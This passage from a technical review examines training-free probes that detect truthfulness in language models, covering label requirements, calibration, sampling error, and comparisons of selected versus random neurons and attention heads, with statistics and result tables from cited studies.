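| The model's default answer (most probable token at each step) | 21.2% |
| Most frequent answer in the sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable answer in the sample | 22.3% |
| Answer with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| A correct answer whenever the sample contains one | 44.3% |

A gain of 2.5 points is small for 1,000 samples per question. In 56% of the questions every sampled answer was wrong, so no ranking could have helped. Adding the correct answer to the sets of samples that lacked it raised the probe's accuracy to 32.0%.

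Ranking also leaves the original problem unsolved, since the best answer in a sample may still be false. A probe can rank answers well yet judge them badly individually. One example in the paper is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe gave the two correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", scores of 0.465 and 0.080. The best wrong answer, "BMW Group", scored 0.065. The ranking is perfect, but a threshold of 0.5 would reject all the candidates.

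Another remedy, which Liu and colleagues tested with TruthV on HaluEval, is to use "Yes" and "No" as the candidates, which turns any single reply into a question with two options. The components then respond to a verdict on the reply instead of the reply itself, so the method depends on the model's ability to check an answer when asked, which may fail on long replies. The weak result on summarisation with Llama-3.2-3B is consistent with such a failure but doesn't establish it.

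We can also compare a statement with its negation. If the word "not" adds a constant $\nu$ to the reading, then, ignoring noise, the statement's reading minus its negation's is $\delta - \nu$ for a true statement and $-\delta - \nu$ for a false one. The subtraction cancels the baseline $b_q$, so a threshold of $-\nu$ separates the two cases. Estimating $\nu$ still requires labelled pairs, and writing the exact negation of a free-form reply is often difficult.

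The bigger risk is that the model may represent truth differently in negated sentences. If the shift reverses, so that true negations have lower readings than false ones, the difference is $\delta - \nu$ whether the statement is true or false, and the subtraction removes truth along with the baseline. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. The probes reached an AUROC above 0.5 on all six topics with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but on none with Llama-2-7B. An AUROC above 0.5 only means better than chance, so even the larger model's result doesn't guarantee that subtraction would be accurate.

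The most direct remedy is to estimate $b_q$ and subtract it. One could take the reading for a known false answer to the same question and subtract it from the new answer's reading. In the four-reading example, the true answer's reading is 0.3 higher than the false answer's on both questions, so a threshold of 0.15 on the difference would work for both. This method needs a suitable false answer for every question, and it assumes that truth shifts the reading by a similar amount each time. The false answer should also have the same form as the new answer, or the subtraction will measure differences in wording.

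Subtracting a baseline follows from Liu and colleagues' finding, but they didn't test it on neurons. They also didn't test negation pairs or votes over sampled answers.

### Thresholds and calibration

A difference-of-means direction gives each answer its own score, so it can classify one answer without comparing it to others. But the score still includes the part of $b_q$ that lies along the direction, and a threshold fitted to one kind of text may work badly on another. For example, Azaria and Mitchell's probe needed a new threshold for sentences the model had written itself.

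The study by Bao and colleagues gives a realistic idea of what a fitted threshold can achieve. They trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin) on simple factual statements. They then applied it to 20 answers per TriviaQA question, sampled from Llama-3.1-8B, and accepted every answer to which the probe gave a probability above 0.5. Without the probe, 55.29% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.26% of them, and 64.06% of those were correct. These figures imply the following breakdown:

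| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 51.4% | 28.8% |
| Rejected | 3.9% | 15.9% |

So the probe kept 93% of the correct answers but also accepted 65% of the wrong ones. It is helpful as a filter, since four out of five answers it rejected were wrong, but more than a third of the answers it accepted were also wrong. With a higher threshold, it would presumably accept fewer answers, and a larger share of them would be correct. Bao and colleagues pooled all the questions, so some of the gain may come from rejecting answers to hard questions. The probe was also trained, so the result doesn't show that a training-free one would do as well.

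Choosing a sensible threshold requires calibrated scores, meaning that about 70% of the answers with a score of 0.7 are true, and likewise for other scores. Bao and colleagues measured calibration with the expected calibration error, which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of true answers in each bin. They also used the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the score and the label (1 for true, 0 for false), which is 0.25 for a probe that always gives 0.5. Calibration alone is not enough, because a probe that gave every TriviaQA answer a score of 0.5529, the share of answers that are true, would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

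Raw probe scores are usually not calibrated. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* points out that mapping them to the range from 0 to 1 doesn't make them probabilities. Vote shares aren't calibrated either. If 70% of the heads choose an answer, its chance of being true may be much lower than 70%, because the heads share errors and only compare it with the other candidates.

The support vector machine was the best calibrated of the four probes that Bao and colleagues tested on question answering. They attribute this partly to Platt scaling, which converts a score $s$ into $\sigma(as + c)$. Platt scaling fits $a$ and $c$ to labelled data, so the method is no longer strictly training-free. One could instead sort labelled examples into bins by score and use the share of true answers in each bin as the probability. But 30 examples in five bins would leave six per bin, and each share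 would have a standard error of up to 20 percentage points.

### Prepared answers and generated answers

Most tests of training-free probes use answers prepared in advance. Model-generated answers differ from these in ways that could make a probe unreliable.

Gekhman and colleagues note that a model often assigns low probability to fabricated false answers, so a probe built on them may measure likelihood instead of truth. Such a probe would tend to classify the model's own mistakes as true, because the model assigned those answers high probability.

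Building the probe from generated answers creates a different risk. A model mostly gives correct answers to questions it knows and wrong ones to questions it doesn't. A probe could therefore learn to detect whether the model knows the answer, rather than whether a given answer is right. To avoid this, Gekhman and colleagues used questions the model had answered correctly by default, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model. They didn't test whether the usual approaches suffer from these problems.

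If a dataset has one true and one false answer to every question, a score that depends only on the question has an AUROC of 0.5. With generated answers, the same score can reach a high AUROC by separating easy questions from hard ones. A high AUROC on paired answers is therefore better evidence that a probe responds to the answer, but it doesn't predict the AUROC on generated answers.

The pilot by Lee and colleagues suggests that the difference can be severe. A direction computed from prepared answers had an AUROC of 0.477 on 817 answers generated by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 of them factual. They contrast this with 0.943 on prepared answers, but that figure appears to come from logistic regression at the best layer. A fairer comparison is the 0.815 that the plain mean difference scored on prepared TruthfulQA answers with the base version of the model, which still implies a large drop. The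 direction computed from generated answers was almost perpendicular to the one from prepared answers, with a cosine of −0.095.

By contrast, Bao and colleagues trained their probe on prepared statements, and it still helped with selective answering when the model generated the answers. The two studies differ in model, probe and dataset, so it's unclear which difference explains the contrasting results. TruthfulQA may be the harder test because its questions invite misconceptions that the model could represent as true. Bao and colleagues tested only short answers, so their result may not extend to long replies, where one probe reading has to cover several claims.

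### When no candidate is true

A vote over candidates always has a winner, even if all the candidates are false. On the 56% of questions where Gekhman and colleagues' samples contained no correct answer, any vote over the samples would have chosen a wrong one. A narrow margin might indicate this problem, but it would be unreliable if many votes went to the same fluent falsehood. Adding "none of these" as a candidate would in principle allow the vote to reject every answer. However, it is worded differently from the other options, so its readings may differ for reasons unrelated to truth.

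Some statements are neither true nor false, or have no truth value that the model could know. *The Trilemma of Truth* uses invented names to create examples such as "Yabury is located in the Southern Zbemaku". A mean-difference probe gave high scores to some of these statements, and to unfinished ones such as "Boston is in". A middling score would also be ambiguous, because it could mean that the model lacks the knowledge, the probe is poor, or the sentence makes no claim. Comparing a statement with its negation doesn't help, since the model may have no support for either.

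The paper's solution is to train separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", and to let them abstain. It decides when they should abstain with conformal prediction, which sets thresholds using the scores on a further labelled set, called the calibration set. The target is 90% correct coverage. The paper also applies this step to the mean-difference probe. Setting the thresholds requires only sorting and counting, so the step could be added to a training-free method. But the coverage guarantee holds on average for new cases that resemble the calibration set, and an invented place name may not resemble anything in it.

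The labels used to train a probe can strongly affect how it classifies such statements. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, trained probes on sixteen models to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved one kind of "neither" statement into the "true" class, retrained the probes and counted how many classifications changed. Up to 40% changed when the moved statements were about invented entities, but at most 8.2% changed when they came from well-known fiction, such as a statement about the city of Bikini Bottom.

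Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters more than linguistic form. Their evidence doesn't fully separate the two, because the fictional names also had unusual combinations of letters, while the invented ones resembled real names. The sets also differed in size. The word-definitions data, for instance, had 3,500 statements with invented words and 2,448 from fiction.

A support set of ordinary multiple-choice questions contains no statements of either kind, so the selection step in NoVo and TruthV cannot identify and discard components that respond the same way to invented facts and true ones.

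## How many labelled examples the selection needs

The size of the support set matters as well as its contents. A component's score on 30 questions is only a rough estimate of its accuracy, and among hundreds of thousands of components, some will score well by luck.

### How many components would pass by luck

A neuron that guesses on 30 two-option questions gets 15 right on average. It gets 24 or more right with probability

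$$P(X \ge 24) = \sum_{k=24}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.0007.$$

If all of Llama-2-7B's roughly 352,000 neurons performed at chance, about 250 would score at least 24, compared with the roughly 350 that TruthV keeps. When questions have more options, a lower score counts as good, but a similar number of components reach it by chance.

| Options | Average score by guessing | Score to reach | Probability | Lucky neurons (of 352,000) | Lucky heads (of 1,024) |
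|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 24 | 0.0007 | about 250 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 16 | 0.0008 | about 290 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 3.75 | 11 | 0.0006 | about 230 | 0.7 |

These averages hold whether or not the components' predictions are independent, but correlations make the number that actually pass much less predictable. If thousands of neurons respond to the length of an answer, and the longer answer happens to be right in 24 of the 30 questions, those neurons all pass.

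If the components' answers were random, the best of 1,024 heads would get 23 or 24 two-option questions right, and the best of 352,000 neurons would get about 27. Having 344 times as many candidates therefore raises the best score expected by chance by only three or four questions.

NoVo chooses from fewer candidates but has a much looser cutoff, because it keeps about 15% of the heads and scores each one in whichever direction works better. If every head's answers to two-option questions were random, the cutoff would be 19 correct answers, and about 205 heads would pass with an average score of 66%.

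### Why selected components do worse on new questions

A component's score on the support set is its true accuracy plus some luck. Choosing the highest-scoring components favours lucky ones as well as accurate ones, and the luck doesn't carry over to new questions. So the selected components nearly always look more accurate on the support set than they are.

Suppose that a tenth of the 352,000 neurons are right 60% of the time on two-option questions, and the rest are at chance. About 250 neurons then get at least 25 of the 30 support questions right, of which about 200 are informative and about 50 are at chance. These 250 neurons average 84% accuracy on the support set but only 58% on new questions.

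The majority vote can still work very well, because the votes of neurons that perform at chance largely cancel out. With an average accuracy of 58%, the neurons' majority would be right more than 99% of the time if their errors were independent. Real neurons share errors, so the actual figure would be lower.

In this example, with ten times as many labelled questions (300), nearly all of the top 250 neurons would be informative, but the voters' average accuracy on new questions would rise only from 58% to 60%.

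Labels matter far more when informative neurons are rare. If only one neuron in a hundred is right 60% of the time and the rest guess, about 310 neurons get 24 or more questions right, but only about 60 of those are informative. Even if their errors were independent, the vote of all 310 would be right only about 75% of the time. With 300 labelled questions, the selection would exclude almost all the guessers, and the vote would again be right more than 99% of the time.

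Ho and colleagues report that the accuracies of Mistral-7B-Instruct's 1,024 heads on TruthfulQA have a standard deviation of 8 points around an average of 37%. A score from 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points, so luck would account for slightly more of the variation in scores than real differences between heads would. If the real differences and the luck are both roughly normally distributed, a head that scores 20 points above average on 30 questions should be about 9 points above average on new ones. If it scores 20 points above average on 200 questions, it should be about 17 points above average on new ones.

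The heads that NoVo selected for TruthfulQA were far from the best available. A quarter of all heads scored higher on TruthfulQA than the average selected head, and at least a quarter of the selected heads scored lower than the median head. This is partly because the 30 questions used to select them came from ARC-Easy rather than TruthfulQA.

### NoVo with 10, 30 and all available questions

Ho and colleagues used 200 labelled examples per dataset to search for the best support-set size and percentile cut. They found that support sets of 30 questions worked well on every dataset and 10 were enough on some, while larger sets brought "greatly diminishing returns". The best cut was usually between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

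The search could only detect fairly large differences. Selection uses 30 of the 200 examples, leaving 170 for measurement. With 170 examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points.

The same paper also allows a more precise comparison for Mistral-7B-Instruct, because Ho and colleagues repeated the selection with 200 random draws of 30 questions and separately selected heads with each full training set.

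| Dataset | 30 questions, average of 200 draws | Full training set | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 62.78% | 70.11% | 7.3 |
| CICERO v1 | 46.81% | 51.48% | 4.7 |
| SWAG | 70.49% | 74.19% | 3.7 |
| PIQA | 76.15% | 79.22% | 3.1 |
| CICERO v2 | 74.41% | 75.73% | 1.3 |
| CosmosQA | 67.64% | 68.94% | 1.3 |
| QASC | 66.70% | 67.60% | 0.9 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 61.75% | 61.67% | −0.1 |
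| Social IQA | 70.34% | 70.21% | −0.1 |

Using the full training set instead of 30 questions gains about 2.5 points on average, so 30 questions capture most of the method's performance on most of the datasets. The full training set beat the best of the 200 draws of 30 questions on the first four datasets in the table, but some draws beat it on the other five. This can happen because NoVo ranks individual heads more accurately with a larger support set but doesn't check how well they complement each other in a vote.

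### How much the choice of questions matters

The random draws covered ten datasets and four models. In 38 of the 40 combinations, the standard deviation of accuracy was at most 1.5 points, and the largest was 1.64. In every combination, the middle half of the accuracies spanned at most 2.3 points.

The vote is fairly stable, although the extremes can be far apart. On HellaSwag with Mistral-7B-Instruct, accuracy ranged from 60.37% to 67.75%. The published results all fall in the middle half, so they don't come from lucky draws.

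The spread is also lopsided. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on CosmosQA, the worst draw was 1.5 points below the average and the best was 5.8 points above it. Nearly every other combination of model and dataset shows the same pattern. This is hard to explain, because an unrepresentative support set should sometimes hurt performance badly. Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the worst cases being this mild.

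Different draws of labelled examples may select different heads even when accuracy is stable, because different sets of weakly predictive heads can be equally accurate when their votes are combined. Ho and colleagues don't report how much the selected sets overlapped.

They tested whether question difficulty matters. They measured a question's difficulty as the percentage of voters that get it wrong, averaged over the 30 questions. Harder support sets could give higher accuracy, but the selection became increasingly ineffective once the questions were so hard that individual heads did little better than guessing.

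Both effects occur because the most useful questions for ranking heads are those that good heads get right and poor heads get wrong. A question that every head answers correctly adds one to every score, so it leaves the ranking unchanged. If every head guesses, the question changes the ranking at random.

However, support sets with the same high average difficulty led to widely varying accuracy, so difficulty is not a reliable guide. Measuring it also takes extra work because it requires a set of voters and a larger pool of labelled questions from which to pick the hard ones. Ho and colleagues recommend difficult questions from the target dataset, and they found that accuracy falls when the support questions differ in style from the target questions.

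### TruthV with 30 labels and with the full training set

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for neurons. The table gives the accuracy gain, in points, from selecting argmax neurons with the full training set instead of 30 questions.

| Model | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | QASC | SWAG | HellaSwag | CosmosQA | CICERO v1 | CICERO v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
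| Qwen3-4B | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.7 | 7.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.0 | 21.5 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 18.3 |

For Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, selecting with 30 questions works nearly as well as selecting with the full training set. On SWAG, Qwen3-4B scores 74.42% with 30 questions and 75.45% with all of them. But Llama-3.2-3B gains more than 10 points from using the full set on five of the seven datasets, so the poor selection noted earlier on QASC also occurs on other datasets.

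The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the extra labels. With the full training set, Liu and colleagues tried keeping several shares of the neurons, between 0.01% and 1%, and reported the best result for each dataset. With 30 questions, they always kept 0.1%. This difference can hardly explain a gap of 21 points, but it could explain many of the gains of one or two points.

They conclude that the useful neurons are salient enough for a few labels to identify reliably. The results for Llama-3.2-3B don't fit this conclusion, and those for the other models don't establish it. As the earlier example shows, a vote can be accurate even when many of the voting neurons perform at chance and were selected by luck. Checking the claim would require comparing the neurons chosen with 30 questions to those chosen with the full training set.

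Good neurons are hard to identify from a few examples on QASC. A neuron with 35.1% accuracy, among the best for that dataset, has only about an even chance of getting 11 or more of 30 questions right, and about 230 neurons that are only as accurate as random guessing would also reach that score.

All four models used the same 30 questions, so an unlucky draw of questions can't fully explain the weak results for Llama-3.2-3B, though a draw may suit one model better than another. Informative neurons may be rarer in Llama-3.2-3B, which would make neurons that score well by chance a bigger problem. Repeating the selection with other draws would show whether the weak results persist.

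### Sampling error in a difference-of-means direction

Small samples also make a difference-of-means direction less accurate, even though computing it doesn't involve selecting components. Each entry of the two averages contains some sampling error, and the errors add up over thousands of entries.

Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and let $\hat\theta$ be the estimate from $n$ independent examples of each class. If both classes have covariance matrix $\Sigma$, each average has covariance $\Sigma/n$. The estimate is then

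$$\hat\theta = \delta + e, \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{n},$$

where $e$ is the sampling error and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances of all the entries. When the errors are spread over many dimensions, very little of $e$ lies along $\delta$, so the two are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $\hat\theta$ is then about $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$. The cosine of its angle to the true direction is therefore

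$$\cos(\hat\theta, \delta) \approx \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n}}.$$

Consider 4,096 dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and a true difference of length 2. With normal distributions, the true direction has an AUROC of 0.92, and the estimates do as follows:

| Examples per class | Cosine to the true direction | Angle | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
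| 15 | 0.09 | 85° | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.22 | 78° | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 55° | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 24° | 0.90 |

With 15 examples per class, the estimate has a cosine of only 0.09 with the true direction, which makes it almost perpendicular and hardly better than guessing. If the true difference stays the same, the number of examples needed for a given cosine grows in proportion to the number of dimensions. For a single attention head with 128 entries, 15 examples per class would give a cosine of 0.44 if the head separates the classes equally well.

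Real activations are usually easier than this, partly because pairing cancels the variation that a true and a false answer to the same question share. If the correlation between the two is $r$ in every direction, the squared error falls to $2(1-r)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/n$. A correlation of 0.9 therefore reduces the squared error as much as using ten times as many examples would, and it raises the cosine for 15 pairs from 0.09 to 0.26.

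The second reason is that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the ratio of the total variance to the variance along $\delta$, which is 4,096 in the table. If most of the variation lies in a few directions and $\delta$ is among them, the ratio might be 100, and 15 unpaired examples per class would give a cosine of 0.48, or 0.87 with pairing. However, if $\delta$ lies along a direction with little variation, the ratio can exceed the number of dimensions, and the estimate is worse than in the table.

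The right ratio for a given model is hard to guess, but you can check how close an estimated direction is to the true one by splitting the data in half and estimating a direction from each half. The cosine between the two estimates is approximately the square of each one's cosine with the true direction, so a cosine of 0.25 between them means each has a cosine of about 0.5 with the true direction.

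### One to ten positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim studied probes when one class is scarce. They had 1 to 10 examples of spam or dishonest answers, and compared probes built with equally few examples of the other class to probes built with many more (1,750 ordinary emails or 340 honest answers). They ran the spam test on Gemma-2-9B and the honesty test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

For the five best probe types, the extra negative examples raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

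For a difference of means, the sampling error suggests why the gain is limited. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative examples, its expected squared length is

$$\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

With five positive and five negative examples, the bracketed term is 0.4. Raising $n_-$ to 1,750 reduces it to 0.2006, about the same as with ten of each. So adding negative examples alone, however many, helps at most as much as doubling both classes.

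Most of the probes in this study were trained (the cosine probe was not), so the formula is only a rough guide to the results. The five best types were picked by their AUROC, which tends to inflate their scores. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes hadn't seen, the extra negatives changed AUROC by only +0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and −0.011 with 50 to 150.

Many small-sample studies tune their probes on extra labelled examples that they leave out of the reported count. Tyagi and Heimersheim avoided this in their main experiments by fixing the probes' settings without a separate validation set. In a further experiment, they tuned the settings on a separate pool of labelled examples, which they did not include in the stated number of positives.

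The results suggest that a few positive examples can be enough for a useful probe, but they don't directly apply to factual truth. Spam is a simple concept for these models, and the honesty test only included questions the model could answer correctly. Truth datasets also usually have plenty of negative examples, since 30 four-option questions provide 90 false answers.

### What a trained method can do with 32 labels

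A shortage of labels doesn't by itself favour training-free methods. In *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, Park, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV) with 32 labelled answers from TruthfulQA, or 64 from each of three other datasets. TSV is a vector of about 4,000 numbers that they add to the residual stream in one layer while the model processes an answer.

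Training adjusts the vector so that truthful and hallucinated answers form separate clusters in the final layer. The method then assigns provisional labels to other answers the model has generated, keeping the proportion of truthful answers the same as in the labelled examples. It adds the 128 answers with the most confident labels to the training data and trains again. A new answer scores higher the closer it is to the centre of the truthful cluster relative to the centre of the hallucinated one.

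With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROCs were as follows:

| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class averages only, 32 or 64 labels | 0.522 | 0.508 | 0.541 | 0.508 |
| TSV, 32 or 64 labels | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.820 | 0.712 |
| TSV, 32 or 64 labels plus unlabelled answers | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.858 | 0.761 |
| TSV, all answers labelled | 0.855 | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.780 |

The first row is the most relevant to training-free probes. Without the vector, the method in effect compares an answer with the average truthful and the average hallucinated example, much like the cosine probe. It barely beats guessing, as the formula for sampling error predicts for about 15 examples per class. This result is only suggestive, because Park and colleagues measured it in the final layer, and a middle layer might work better. The same labels were enough to train a good detector, so most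 of the difference comes from the method, not a lack of information in the labels.

TSV also needed labels for validation. Park and colleagues used another 100 question-answer pairs from each dataset for this, so the total for TruthfulQA is 132 rather than 32. TSV performed noticeably worse with only 8 labelled examples. Park and colleagues labelled the answers automatically by comparing each one with a reference answer, so the same number of careful human labels might give different results.

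Even ordinary logistic regression can sometimes work with few labels. *Role-Break in Attention Heads* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used it to detect answers that misdescribe an image, from 3,072 measurements of where a model's attention heads attend. On one benchmark, 50 examples per class gave an AUROC of 0.936, and about 2,400 per class gave 0.969. The result shows that a trained probe can work well with far more weights than examples, although contradictions of an image may be much easier to detect than factual errors.

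None of these studies compares a trained method with NoVo or TruthV on the same labels. The tasks also differ, since TSV scores single answers that the model generates, while NoVo and TruthV choose between supplied candidates. The published figures therefore don't show which approach uses labels more efficiently.

### Measuring accuracy with 30 labels

Someone with only 30 labelled questions also has to find out whether the probe works. If a probe gets 21 of 30 new questions right, its measured accuracy is 70%, with a standard error of

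$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{30}} \approx 0.084.$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 83%, so on two-option questions the probe could be excellent or only slightly better than guessing. Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either side takes roughly 320 questions. AUROC is also imprecise on small samples. With 15 true and 15 false examples, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.08.

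Testing two methods on the same questions makes them easier to compare, but 30 questions can still be too few to show which is more accurate. Suppose one method is 8 points more accurate than the other, which is typical of TruthV's lead over NoVo, and exactly one of them is right on 30% of the questions. With 30 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, larger than the difference itself. Clearly distinguishing the lead from chance would take about 180 questions.

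These calculations assume that the 30 questions played no part in the selection. If they did, the result can be meaningless. For example, if every neuron's answers in Llama-2-7B were independent random guesses on two-option questions and TruthV kept the best 350 neurons, each of those would be right on about 80% of the support questions. Their vote would then get practically all 30 right, but only half of any new questions.

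Cross-validation avoids this bias without extra labels. The builder could select components with 20 of the questions, test them on the other 10, and rotate until every question has been used for testing. But the final measurement still uses 30 questions, so the error bar remains about as wide, and each selection uses only 20.

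## Whether the selected components are better than random ones

Choosing components with labels is only worthwhile if the chosen ones predict truthfulness better than components picked at random. The control is to test random sets of the same size, read out in the same way, with enough sets that one unusually good set doesn't determine the result. Without this control, a high AUROC for 100 selected neurons may only mean that any 100 neurons would score about as well.

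If the selected components beat random ones, they are unusually good at predicting truth. But they may still be responding to something that accompanies truth, such as familiar wording. To rule this out, researchers need test material in which truth and the other feature vary separately. Good prediction also doesn't show that the model uses these components to produce true answers. To test that, researchers have to change the components' activations and check that the answers change more than they do when random components are changed in the same way.

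### Random neurons with a trained classifier

Four studies from 2026 compare selected and random components, and all four train classifiers on the components they pick. Lee and colleagues selected single entries of the residual-stream vector, which they call neurons although these aren't the MLP neurons that TruthV reads. They fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They then ranked the entries by the size of their weights and trained a new probe on the best ones. These are averages over their nine combinations of model and dataset:

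| Entries used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All (3,584 to 4,096) | 0.950 |
| Best 200 | 0.933 |
| Best 100 | 0.919 |
| Best 50 | 0.896 |
| Random 100 | 0.840 |

Lee and colleagues report that the best 200 entries recover 98.3% of the full AUROC. Guessing would already recover 53%, so that percentage makes the result look better than it is. At equal size, the best 100 entries clearly outperform the random 100. But the random 100, less than 3% of the vector, still achieve about three quarters of the full probe's lead over guessing.

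Derogar Odolou and colleagues ran stricter controls on MLP neurons. They compared about 4,000 neurons chosen by their NeuroActiSep score with several other sets of the same size, using a linear probe and held-out parts of the dataset they had used to rank the neurons.

| Neurons | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
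| Low scores but large variation | 0.600 | 0.577 | 0.568 |
| Lowest scores | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets did slightly better than the selected ones on all three models. The ranking is still informative, since low-scoring neurons did far worse, even when their readings varied a lot. The selected sets probably fell behind the random ones because of redundancy. Each neuron is scored separately, so the top 4,000 can include many with the same information, while a random set includes some good neurons and more variety.

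Selected neurons did better against random ones when the sets were small. Derogar Odolou and colleagues took between 4 and 256 top neurons and compared each set with 250 random sets that had the same number of neurons from each layer. Matching the layers matters because early layers carry little information about truthfulness, so an unmatched random set would tend to do worse. The researchers ranked the neurons on one dataset but trained the classifiers on labels from the dataset being tested. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size on all three models, with the largest lead for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it at sizes up to 64 on Mistral-7B, beat it slightly at sizes up to 128 on Llama-3-8B, and never beat it on Qwen2.5-7B.

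*Readable but Not Controllable* reports a similar pattern for medical questions. Its probes predict from the end of the prompt whether a model will answer wrongly. They use neurons from a single layer, ranked by each neuron's own AUROC, whether its activation is higher or lower for wrong answers. The selected neurons clearly beat random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and the two performed about the same near 300. Larger sets eventually did worse, and the whole layer did worse than 500 random neurons on all four models.

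However, the main medical AUROCs pool four datasets with very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA-7B, for example, got 75% of the questions wrong in one dataset and 7% in another. A probe could therefore do well by detecting which dataset a question came from. The last column below gives the AUROC of a score based only on the dataset's error rate, calculated from the published counts.

| Model | Selected neurons | 500 random neurons | Whole layer | Dataset's error rate alone |
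|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.808 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.72 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.796 | 0.789 | 0.782 | 0.77 |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.767 | 0.763 | 0.739 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.815 | 0.67 |

For PMC-LLaMA-7B, knowing which dataset a question came from predicts truthfulness almost as well as the probe does. Within each of the two sets of exam questions, the probe's AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.60. The agreement between selected and random neurons on that model may mostly show that both encode a question's format. The result for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is better evidence, because its probes had AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.78 within the same two datasets.

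### Random attention heads

Guo and colleagues tested how much the choice of head matters in HalluTracer. They ranked the heads within each layer by their trained probes' AUROC on the training data. For this test, they used one head per layer and averaged the predicted probabilities over all layers. These figures are averages over three models and three datasets:

| Head used in each layer | AUROC |
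|---|---|
| Best on the training data | 0.892 |
| Random, 50 draws | 0.888 |
| Worst on the training data | 0.877 |

In the nine separate cases, the best head outperformed a random one by at most 0.007. Guo and colleagues also replaced the selected heads with the whole residual stream at each layer, which needs no selection. On two of the datasets, AUROC changed by at most 0.005, and on the third it rose by 0.018 to 0.023 for all five models tested.

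This is a weak test of selection, because every set contains one head from each of 28 or 32 layers, and one poor head has little effect on an average over that many. NoVo, by contrast, can select many heads from one layer and none from another, which means much of its selection is a choice between layers.

### What this implies for voting

A trained classifier can use a mediocre component by giving it a small weight, reversing its sign, or using it to cancel unwanted variation in another component. A vote can't do any of this once its components and their directions are fixed. None of these four studies tested voting with random components, so their results don't show that NoVo or TruthV would work as well with random heads or neurons. They do show that a good score from selected components is weak evidence that the rest of the model lacks the information.

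A fairer control for voting would also let each random neuron vote by argmax or argmin, whichever did better on the support set. Standard TruthV makes every neuron vote by argmax, but about half of all neurons are probably more active on false answers, so the votes of random neurons would largely cancel out even if every neuron carried information.

Even this control needs careful interpretation. Imagine that all 352,000 neurons are equally informative on two-option questions. Half are right 55% of the time by argmax and the other half are right 55% of the time by argmin, with independent errors. With 30 support questions, 350 voters would do as follows on new questions:

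| Voters | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| Random, all by argmax | 50% |
| Random, each in its better direction on the support set | 78% |
| The 350 with the most right answers by argmax | 96% |

As a group, the selected neurons easily beat random ones, although no individual neuron is better than any other. Selection helps only because a high score makes the direction of a neuron's vote more certain. About 98% of the selected neurons vote in the right direction, compared with 71% of the random neurons whose directions come from the same 30 questions. So if selected neurons beat random ones, selection improves the vote, but the information may still be spread across all the neurons.

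NoVo's selected heads were only slightly more accurate individually than the average head, so a vote of random heads with well-chosen directions might do better than expected. Comparing the two would take little compute, because it needs no extra runs of the model.

### Whether the same components come up again

If many components carry the same information, a small change in the data can alter which ones are selected. Lee and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and made five selections, leaving out a different part each time. Only four entries were in the top 20 all five times. Any two selections shared three quarters of their training data, so selections from separate samples would probably agree less. Four is still far more than chance would produce, so a few entries seem consistently useful.

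Part of this instability comes from the L1 penalty. When two entries carry nearly the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and changing a few examples can change which one is kept. NoVo and TruthV would keep both, but their selections can still change because scores from 30 questions are noisy.

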